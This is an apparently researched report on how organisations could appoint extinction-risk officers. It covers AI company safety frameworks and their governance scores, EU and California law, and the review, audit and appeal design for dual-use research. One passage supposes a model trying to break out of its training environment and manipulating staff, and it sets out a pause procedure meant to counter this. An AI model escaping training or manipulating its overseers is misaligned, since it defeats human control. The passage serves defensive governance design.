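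In China, DeepSeek was one of 17 companies that signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. Among other things, the companies agreed to test their models and set up safety teams or similar structures. DeepSeek does not appear to have publicly named anyone as responsible for catastrophic risk.

### How the written promises scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of 12 companies. It scores each company from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, taken from a model of risk management based on industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. It gives a reason for each of the 780 scores, so readers can check them.

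Anthropic scored highest, with only 34% overall, and the median company scored 18%. A company that combined the best practices from across the group would have scored 54%. The gap between the median and the combined best practices was widest in governance, at 20% versus 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could copy the risk officer and audit team roles used in older industries, whereas nobody may yet know how to measure some of the risks of advanced AI.

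The table shows some of the governance scores for the five best-known developers, along with Microsoft and the Emirati company G42.

| Company | Executive risk officer | Internal audit | External audit | Governance overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 25% | 75% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 0% | 50% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| Meta | 0% | 0% | 10% | 15% |
| xAI | 0% | 10% | 10% | 16% |
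| Microsoft | 25% | 50% | 10% | 25% |
| G42 | 25% | 25% | 90% | 38% |

Stelling and colleagues gave eight of the 12 companies zero for an executive risk officer. OpenAI scored 90% each for its Safety Advisory Group and its board's safety committee, but only 50% for the ability to challenge management, because its leaders can make decisions without the advisory group taking part. Anthropic scored 10% for an advisory committee because it asks for feedback on decisions but has no standing group to give it.

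OpenAI scored zero even though it was advertising for a head of preparedness in the month of the study. Stelling and colleagues scored companies on what their frameworks committed them to, and OpenAI's did not commit it to having such an executive. This is presumably why the company could leave the post empty for ten months without breaking its own rules. Anthropic's policy does require it to maintain a Responsible Scaling Officer.

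Even Anthropic lost marks for its officer, because Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officer belonged to the first line, which makes decisions, or the second, which challenges them. They rated the policy as it stood before the February 2026 rewrite, but the current version is no clearer. The officer approves models, which sounds like first-line work, but also receives complaints and checks contracts, which sounds like second-line work. Both known officers also held senior technical posts, so the first line seems the better description. That leaves Anthropic without an obvious second line for its most important decisions.

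These scores are based on company documents, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The scoring also involved judgement. None of the 12 companies was Chinese. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, published a broader rating that same month and gave all three Chinese developers it covered, including DeepSeek, a D or lower.

### What the law requires

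Two sets of rules now deal with who is responsible inside AI companies. The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks, and they can show that they comply by following a code of practice. Signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office and assign four responsibilities:

| Responsibility | An arrangement the code accepts |
|---|---|
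| Oversight | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee |
| Managing the risk | Executives who run the work that creates it, such as the head of research |
| Support and monitoring | Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | A chief audit executive or an outside assessor |

The code also requires companies to give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power, which matters because testing a large model can be expensive. It doesn't strictly require a chief risk officer, since it allows other arrangements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though it still has to obey the Act.

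California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and describe the internal governance that will ensure they do. It doesn't require them to appoint an officer to oversee this. The law defines catastrophic risk by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

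SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A named officer would clearly qualify, but an ordinary engineer who discovered the same danger might have to rely on more general laws. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously, and must pass the reports on to the company's directors and officers.

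The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, or about $1 million every eight minutes. European fines can reach 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover, which for Anthropic would be about $2 billion if revenue continued at that rate for a year.

Enforcement has barely started. The AI Office could not fine developers of general-purpose models before August 2026. Stelling and colleagues note that in California it is unclear what counts as a developer breaking its own framework. In February 2026, for example, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, whose wording was ambiguous.

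California sued OpenAI in November over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the company's safeguards were inadequate, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. If the case goes to trial, it may reveal who at OpenAI was responsible for monitoring the model. So far, neither law seems to have led to a penalty for assigning responsibility badly.

### Should safety staff work for the head of research?

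OpenAI defends its new structure by saying that "strong research leaders" now handle each kind of risk. There is a good case for this, because safety staff who belong to the research organisation can see a model while it is still in training, when it is easiest to change. They are also more likely to understand it. A leader in charge of both research and safety can order a safeguard that uses 20% more computing power, whereas a separate safety department might have to persuade research leaders to accept it.

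Critics reply that the same leader can just as easily decide that the safeguard isn't worth it. Stelling and colleagues argue that independent oversight in other industries helps stop commercial pressure from overriding safety. The *Columbia* accident supports their argument. At OpenAI, safety now reports to a research vice president. David Robinson, who resigned that autumn, thought the problem was the company's culture, which a new reporting line might not change.

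The Hugging Face attack could support arguments for or against a separate team. Such a team might have questioned OpenAI's low estimate of what the model could do, or might have known too little about the model to do so. The attack happened around the time of the merger, so it is poor evidence about how well the merged organisation works.

The EU code suggests a way to have both. The head of research would remain responsible for making the models safe, with as many safety researchers as the work needs, and an executive outside research would check the results. Glaese could fill the research role at OpenAI but not the checking role, and Kaplan's job as chief science officer would probably rule him out of the checking role at Anthropic. Both companies could appoint someone else to check the results without moving any safety researchers out of the research organisation.

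## How a research organisation could set up the role

An organisation that wants an extinction-risk officer must first decide which harms the officer will look for. A job limited to human extinction takes little time, but it gives the officer almost no practice and lets them ignore an experiment that might start a pandemic. If the job covers every harm to society, the officer will soon be handling privacy complaints.

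German experience suggests that the role will expand into other security concerns unless somebody sets its limits. Germany has at least 122 committees or similar bodies that advise scientists on research that others could misuse. *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation* (Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert, 2024) reports two projects that the committees advised against entirely in 2022 and 2023. One committee considered its project an arms collaboration, and the other project had Chinese partners who work with China's military. Sixteen committees had also discussed export controls. These may be good reasons to worry about a project, but somebody who knows export law isn't necessarily able to check a virology protocol.

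A reasonable compromise is for the role to cover any project that could plausibly kill, say, a million people, and to send other problems to the offices that already deal with them. People will argue about borderline cases wherever the line is.

The organisation also needs a way to choose projects for review. A list of dangerous germs and methods is quick to check and makes clear to scientists which work needs review, but it misses new dangers. An open question, such as "what is the worst thing this could do outside the laboratory?", might catch them, but scientists will interpret it differently. The US policy of July 2026 moved away from a fixed list of pathogens, and 虎嗅网 reports complaints that researchers can't easily tell in advance whether an experiment would break the rules. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some supporters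 of tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will cause confusion. It seems best to use a short list for obvious cases and one open question for the rest.

Projects also change after they start. The German committees' guiding questions include whether to look at a project again once its risks are easier to judge. Scientists should therefore have to go back to the officer if they change the plan or get a result that frightens them.

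### How much work would this be?

Suppose a university starts 2,000 projects a year, and two of them are truly dangerous. Every lead scientist fills in a short questionnaire, which catches 90% of dangerous projects and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The officer spends two hours checking each flagged project, with the same error rates, and sends the worrying ones to a panel of experts. The panel spends 40 hours on each. These rates are invented, but they show where the time goes:

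1. The questionnaire flags 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 dangerous projects and 0.05 × 1,998 = 99.9 harmless ones, so about 102 go to the officer.
2. The officer passes on 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.6 dangerous projects and 0.05 × 99.9 = 5 harmless ones, so about seven go to the panel.
3. The checks take about 200 hours and the panel cases about 265, or roughly 470 hours in all.
4. About 0.4 dangerous projects a year never reach the panel, which is one every two and a half years.

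The officer's checks save a lot of time. If all 102 flagged projects went straight to the panel, the panel would need about 4,070 hours to review them. But it would miss only 0.2 dangerous projects a year instead of 0.4. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) describes a similar arrangement for scientific papers, in which ordinary reviewers flag worrying submissions for a specialist committee. Only the committee needs thorough training, but ordinary reviewers will fail to flag some papers that the committee should have seen.

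The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Projects to officer | Projects to panel | Hours a year | Dangerous projects missed a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 102 | 7 | 470 | 0.4 |
| Only one dangerous project every five years | 100 | 5 | 410 | 0.04 |
| Researchers hide danger, so the questionnaire catches 30% | 101 | 6 | 420 | 1.5 |
| Officer passes on 20% of false alarms | 102 | 22 | 1,070 | 0.4 |
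| Vague question flags 46% of harmless projects | 921 | 48 | 3,740 | 0.4 |

When dangerous projects are rarer, the workload hardly falls, because nearly all of it comes from false alarms. With one dangerous project every five years, only about one panel case in 32 involves a dangerous project. Experts who have reviewed 31 false alarms may not read the next file very carefully.

The last row uses a figure from Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*. They asked experienced reviewers what share of synthetic biology research could be dual-use research of concern, the US government's term for work that others could directly misuse to do serious harm. Their answers averaged 46% but ranged from 3% to 100%. A university that left the term undefined could need two full-time people instead of about three months of one person's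 time.

German committees see far fewer cases than the example predicts. Surveys found at least 124 cases between 2016 and 2023, or about one per committee in eight years. The true number is higher, since only about half the institutions' contact people answered the latest survey. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert report that worrying research is rare, and they may well be right. But the contact people estimated their committees' visibility within their institutions at below 50% on average, so some scientists with a worrying project may not have known whom to ask.

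### When researchers hide the danger

The row on hidden danger should worry a university most, because misses nearly quadruple while the workload falls. Anyone who looked only at hours and cases would think the system had become more efficient.

Scientists can understate the risks of their work without lying. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that grant applicants have little incentive to mention possible harms, because funders' criteria concentrate on benefits. In Stanford's ethics review, researchers often named a danger and then argued that it was unlikely. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes changing the form so that applicants also had to explain what they would do about the danger.

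According to *iGEM and Gene Drives*, teams in iGEM, an international student competition in synthetic biology, must declare on a form any plan to use gene drives, and the organisers can disqualify those that don't. The organisers know that many teams miss or ignore the rules, so they also check each team's general project description for undeclared work.

A university could do the same by having the officer read some proposals that the questionnaire did not flag. Choosing them at random would be nearly useless. If the questionnaire misses 1.4 dangerous projects a year, an officer who reads 5% of all unflagged proposals would find one about every 16 years. If all the missed projects are among 200 in fields such as virology and advanced AI, reading half of those 200 would find about 0.6 a year. This would also double the workload, since the extra checks would produce extra panel cases. It assumes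 that the officer can spot danger in a proposal whose author has left it out, which may be optimistic.

### Can experts agree on what is dangerous?

Nobody has measured the error rates in the example, and 90% may be too high for both the officer and the questionnaire. Greene and colleagues had 18 experts and 49 students assess up to four real iGEM projects each. The projects had raised concern, but none was on the US government's lists for compulsory review. For two of the projects, the experts' risk ratings covered four of the five points on the scale, and the experts agreed with each other no more than the students did. The projects were borderline cases, and the experts worked alone and could not question the teams, so a real panel might do better.

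A small panel can also miss a minority view by chance. Eight experts assessed a project that used insects to spread a protective virus among crops, and two of them wanted to stop it. If a quarter of all reviewers would agree with those two, a panel of five has about a 24% chance (0.75⁵) of including no one who does. For a project that one expert in eight wanted to stop, the chance is 51%, and the panel would need 23 reviewers to bring it below 5%.

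A university could ask two dozen people for a one-page opinion before the panel of five meets, since it can't convene 23 people for 40 hours. Greene and colleagues also recommend that panel members each think privately and state their views before discussion begins, so that confident members don't sway the rest.

### Advising, delaying and stopping

Scientists have less reason to hide things from an officer who can only advise, but a director can ignore the advice. Giving the officer the power to stop a project permanently makes them harder to ignore, but one person's mistake could then end valuable research.

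A power to delay is a sensible middle course. The officer could hold up any project for 30 days without asking permission, but only the panel could extend the delay. In the original example, holding up every panel case would delay about seven projects a year, five of them harmless. The university must also decide what happens if the panel hasn't finished by day 30. If the project then starts automatically, a slow panel has in effect approved it. If a project could do irreversible harm, the delay should last until somebody signs an approval.

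Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, would give the power to pause to far more people. The paper imagines that the US government has taken over the country's most advanced AI development and runs it as one project, without arguing that this should happen. Suppose an engineer there sees a model trying to break out of its training environment:

1. The engineer, however junior, tells a designated contact to halt the training run. Senior staff take turns as the contact, and avoid dealing with the model during their turn so that it can't manipulate them.
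2. Within an hour, a written justification goes to the project's auditors and its risk-monitoring team.
3. If they find the threat credible, it goes to the project's board and a senior government official within several more hours.
4. The board decides whether to extend the pause. Before training resumes, the technical team must present evidence that it is safe, and a supermajority of the board must agree.

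Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can pull a cord that stops production. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that somebody could halt the project out of malice and offers a weaker version, in which staff can only request a pause, but prefers the stronger one in case a model becomes dangerous within hours. Few university experiments become dangerous that quickly, so a university could usually rely on its ordinary emergency rules and the officer's 30 days.

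### Who estimates the risk and who accepts it?

Hastings-Woodhouse also divides the job among separate groups. The risk-monitoring team estimates the risk, and auditors check the safety work. The board, which has legal powers from Congress and is made up mostly of technical experts, decides whether to accept the risk.

A 1983 report by the US National Research Council gives the reason for separating estimates from decisions. An estimate should describe the risk as accurately as possible, but a decision involves value judgements, so somebody who does both may skew the estimate to suit the decision. The Council did not go as far as recommending separate staff, because they might stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes justify separating them anyway, and suggests weekly meetings to keep them in touch.

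Hastings-Woodhouse concedes a good deal:

- Nobody has a well-established method for forecasting AI catastrophes, and experts disagree enormously.
- It is much less clear who counts as an expert on AI risk than on nuclear safety.
- The board is supposed to judge only technical safety, but fear of falling behind another country could affect how much risk it accepts.
- Nobody may be able to show that a very advanced model is safe before it is possible to build one, so following the rules would in effect delay AGI.

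Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that delay. A government that had merged its AI companies in order to win a race might not.

A university could copy only the separation of roles, with the officer estimating the risk and a committee with no stake in the project deciding whether to accept it. At Brookhaven, the same four physicists did both at first.

### Reporting line, term, dismissal and budget

These choices decide whether an officer can afford to annoy people.

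| Choice | Option | Reason for it | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to | Head of research | Hears about plans early | Works for the person whose projects are at stake |
| | President or chief executive | Can get quick action | That person also wants the grant or the product |
| | Board committee | Has less stake in any one project | Meets rarely and may not follow the science |
| Term | Open-ended | Builds experience | Officer may try to please whoever can end the job |
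| | One fixed term of six years | Nobody can reward leniency with a second term | Officer leaves when most experienced |
| Dismissal | By a manager | Removes a bad officer quickly | Removes a good one just as quickly |
| | By a board vote, with reasons sent to the main funder | Makes retaliation visible | May keep a poor officer in place for months |
| Budget | Set each year by the research office | Follows the workload | Research office can cut it after an awkward report |
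| | Set for several years by the board | Protects the officer | Money may sit unused |

For most organisations, the board should appoint the officer, set the role's budget and decide any dismissal, while a senior manager outside research handles everyday matters such as office space. To avoid Silicon Valley Bank's mistake, the board should also meet the officer in private, and it needs at least one member who can follow the science. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the US board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons facilities, whose members must by law be respected experts in nuclear safety.

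In the worked example, reading flagged projects takes the officer only about five weeks a year. Visiting laboratories, reopening old cases and reading unflagged proposals would take longer, so a half-time post is more realistic. The officer will sometimes need calculations from a physicist or virologist who doesn't work for the university, so the budget should cover those too.

### Auditing the people who manage the risk

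An officer also needs information that colleagues may prefer to keep to themselves. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, sort such information into four kinds:

- structural, such as organisation charts and board minutes;
- procedural, such as the written steps for testing a model;
- operational, such as interviews and incident records;
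- technical, such as system logs and the model itself.

With only the first two, an auditor can tell whether a company has sensible rules, but not whether anybody follows them. If the company withholds information the auditors need, Gomez and colleagues want the auditors to say that they can give only "limited assurance". An extinction-risk officer could do the same in any report based only on the documents a laboratory chose to hand over.

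Gomez and colleagues propose an audit team whose head reports to the company's board. The head starts with a disaster, such as criminals using a model for a catastrophic cyberattack, and traces the steps that would lead to it. At each step, something should prevent the harm or limit it. The team then audits the safeguards that matter most, at three levels:

| Level | What auditors check | Advantage | Weakness |
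|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests detect dangerous abilities and filters block harmful answers | Looks directly at the source of the danger | Findings go out of date quickly and checks can delay releases |
| System | Whether access controls, monitoring and emergency plans work | Findings last longer | Can't show how dangerous the model is |
| Governance | Whether the right people make decisions with the right information | Cheapest and least disruptive | Can look fine while the safeguards fail |

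The credit-reporting company Equifax shows why looking only at governance is not enough. It had documented its risks and written policies for handling incidents, but it did not fix known security holes, which attackers used in 2017.

In a sample plan, Gomez and colleagues allow 100 working days for auditing a company's tests of a model's hacking abilities, 100 for its filters and 80 for its emergency response. That is more than a year's work for one auditor. The first audit alone would take about 20 weeks, longer than the roughly 110 days that Gomez and colleagues give as the usual gap between major model releases. They therefore recommend annual audits mainly for things that change slowly, and quick reviews, lasting six to eight weeks, after a surprise. Software could monitor some safeguards continuously, but someone would have to audit the software.

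Gomez and colleagues favour an audit head who works for the company and brings in outside specialists when necessary. The head knows the company and can limit what the specialists see, and the specialists make the findings more credible. But sharing technical secrets makes theft more likely, and frequent audits take safety staff away from their own work. Gomez and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows the best mix of insiders and outsiders, or how to audit some of the newer safeguards.

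These auditors would report faults but would not decide whether to release a model. Managers would have to name somebody to fix each fault by a set date. The auditors would be a useful check on an extinction-risk officer but a poor substitute for one, because they would test safeguards against dangers that somebody has already thought of.

### Appeals

If a scientist can appeal against a delay but a worried colleague cannot appeal against an approval, the system will tend to let projects through.

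Hastings-Woodhouse recommends copying a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission procedure for staff who disagree with a safety decision. Three people with relevant expertise, ideally from outside the complainant's chain of command, review the case. In Hastings-Woodhouse's version, the complainant stays anonymous, can have a representative speak for them, and can appeal the panel's decision.

A university should choose at least some reviewers from outside. Outsiders will need time to understand the project, and in a small field they may be the scientist's friends or competitors. Two universities could review each other's appeals cheaply, though each might go easy on the other, hoping for the same in return.

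### What should the officer publish?

If the officer publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether the job is real, but publishing every detail could help somebody build a weapon. A malicious reader can learn where to look even from a short notice that the university stopped an experiment.

Germany's committees reported discussing 30 projects in 2022 and 2023, but for half of them the contact people didn't name the scientific field. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert think confidentiality is the likely reason. Confidentiality may be justified in each case, but it means committees elsewhere can't learn much from these projects.

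An officer could write two versions of each report. A short public version would describe the danger in general terms and give the decision and the reasons for it. The full version would go to the board and one outside expert, who would confirm publicly that the short version was fair. This takes extra time, and readers have to trust the expert. For the most dangerous subjects, the officer might publish only the yearly totals of projects flagged, delayed and stopped.

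The scientists' own results need similar care. One German committee asked researchers working on potential pandemic germs to submit risky results for another review before publishing them. It is better to agree on this review before the experiment, because a scientist with an exciting result and a competitor close behind will not want to delay publication.

### Judging an officer when nothing happens

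An absence of deaths doesn't show that the officer has done well, because there may have been nothing to prevent. Counting the projects an officer stops is no better, because it rewards stopping harmless ones. Completed forms are also poor evidence. In the study by Greene and colleagues, students rated each project's risk before and after answering a long set of questions based on US government guidance, and on average their ratings barely changed.

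The board could instead test the system by slipping, say, ten fake proposals into the questionnaire each year, each with a serious hidden danger. In the worked example, about eight should reach the panel (0.9 × 0.9 = 81%). A system that caught only half would catch eight or more about one year in 18, so a score that high would be evidence that the system catches more than half. The fakes should use dangers that are already public, because inventing a new way to start a pandemic would itself be dangerous. Scientists may resent the exercise, and the fakes would test only for dangers that the board could imagine.

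The board could also ask an outsider to redo a few closed cases. Experts disagree so much that a different answer wouldn't prove the officer wrong. It would be a clearer fault if the officer had approved a virus experiment and the file didn't discuss what would happen if the virus escaped. Officers who make forecasts should include some that the board can check within a year, such as whether a new model will pass a particular test.

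### Versions for four kinds of organisation

| | Small institute | University | AI company | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the job | Officer shared by about 15 institutes | One officer, with experts on call | Executive outside research, with a small team | Review office |
| When they look | Questionnaire and regular visits | Questionnaire and checks in risky fields | Before and during training, and before internal use or release | Before releasing money |
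| Power | Delay for 30 days | Delay for 30 days | Pause training or release until the board decides | Withhold the grant |
| Answers to | Joint board of the institutes | Committee of the university's board | Board committee | Funder's board |
| Main weakness | Rarely in the building | Can't understand every field | Rivals may carry on | Sees little after paying |

If a small institute starts 40 projects a year and the same share are dangerous as at the university, it would have one dangerous project every 25 years on average. Fifteen such institutes would need about 140 hours a year of checks and panel time between them, so sharing an officer makes sense. In Bavaria, 15 universities and a competence centre already share an ethics committee that covers research others could misuse. Each institute would still need somebody on site who knows when to call the officer.

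A university can use the system in the worked example with few changes. It should put the officer in touch with the biosafety and radiation offices, which already visit many of the relevant laboratories, and leave immediate dangers to those offices.

An AI company needs an executive who is available every day, because its models can change between committee meetings. The executive should have no other job in research or products, though the known holders of Anthropic's post have had one. Engineers should be able to pause a training run themselves, and auditors should check the executive's work as well as the engineers'.

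A funder can save time by reviewing only the proposals it wants to pay for, as Stanford's institute did. If it funds a fifth of the proposals it receives, this cuts the work by about four-fifths. But then nobody at the funder checks the rejected projects, and someone else may still pay for them. Bernstein and colleagues also had to leave the final decision to Stanford's funding programme.

Funders can also require other organisations to create the post. Germany's research ministry already requires applicants to some programmes to check for possible misuse and to involve their institution's committee, if it has one, before applying. In the US, a draft biosafety policy from NIH (2026) would require each institution to promise in writing that it will comply. NIH would have to approve the promise, which would last four years. Each institution would also have to keep a current list of its biosafety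 committee's members on its website. A funder could require such a list to name an extinction-risk officer too. This would take almost no extra work, though a name on a website doesn't show that the officer has any time or power to do the job.

### Where an officer is the wrong tool

A history institute or a laboratory that tests concrete doesn't need an extinction-risk officer. It could save the salary by naming someone to contact in the unlikely event that a project worries anyone.

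Appointing an officer is also a poor way to settle a single, very hard scientific question. If physicists want to know whether a new collider could destroy the Earth, the laboratory should pay two independent groups to work on the question and have a third group look for their mistakes. An officer could make sure this happens and keep track of the answers, but shouldn't decide who is right.

An officer at one company also cannot do anything about its rivals. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a single national project could set firm limits because it would have no domestic rivals, but even that project would have to watch China. Companies that fear each other need a law or an agreement that covers all of them.

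An officer may even do harm in an organisation whose leaders have already decided to ignore the advice. The leaders can point to the post when outsiders complain, and scientists may take their worries to the officer instead of to a regulator who could act on them. A funder or government that suspects a laboratory of this should send its own inspectors.
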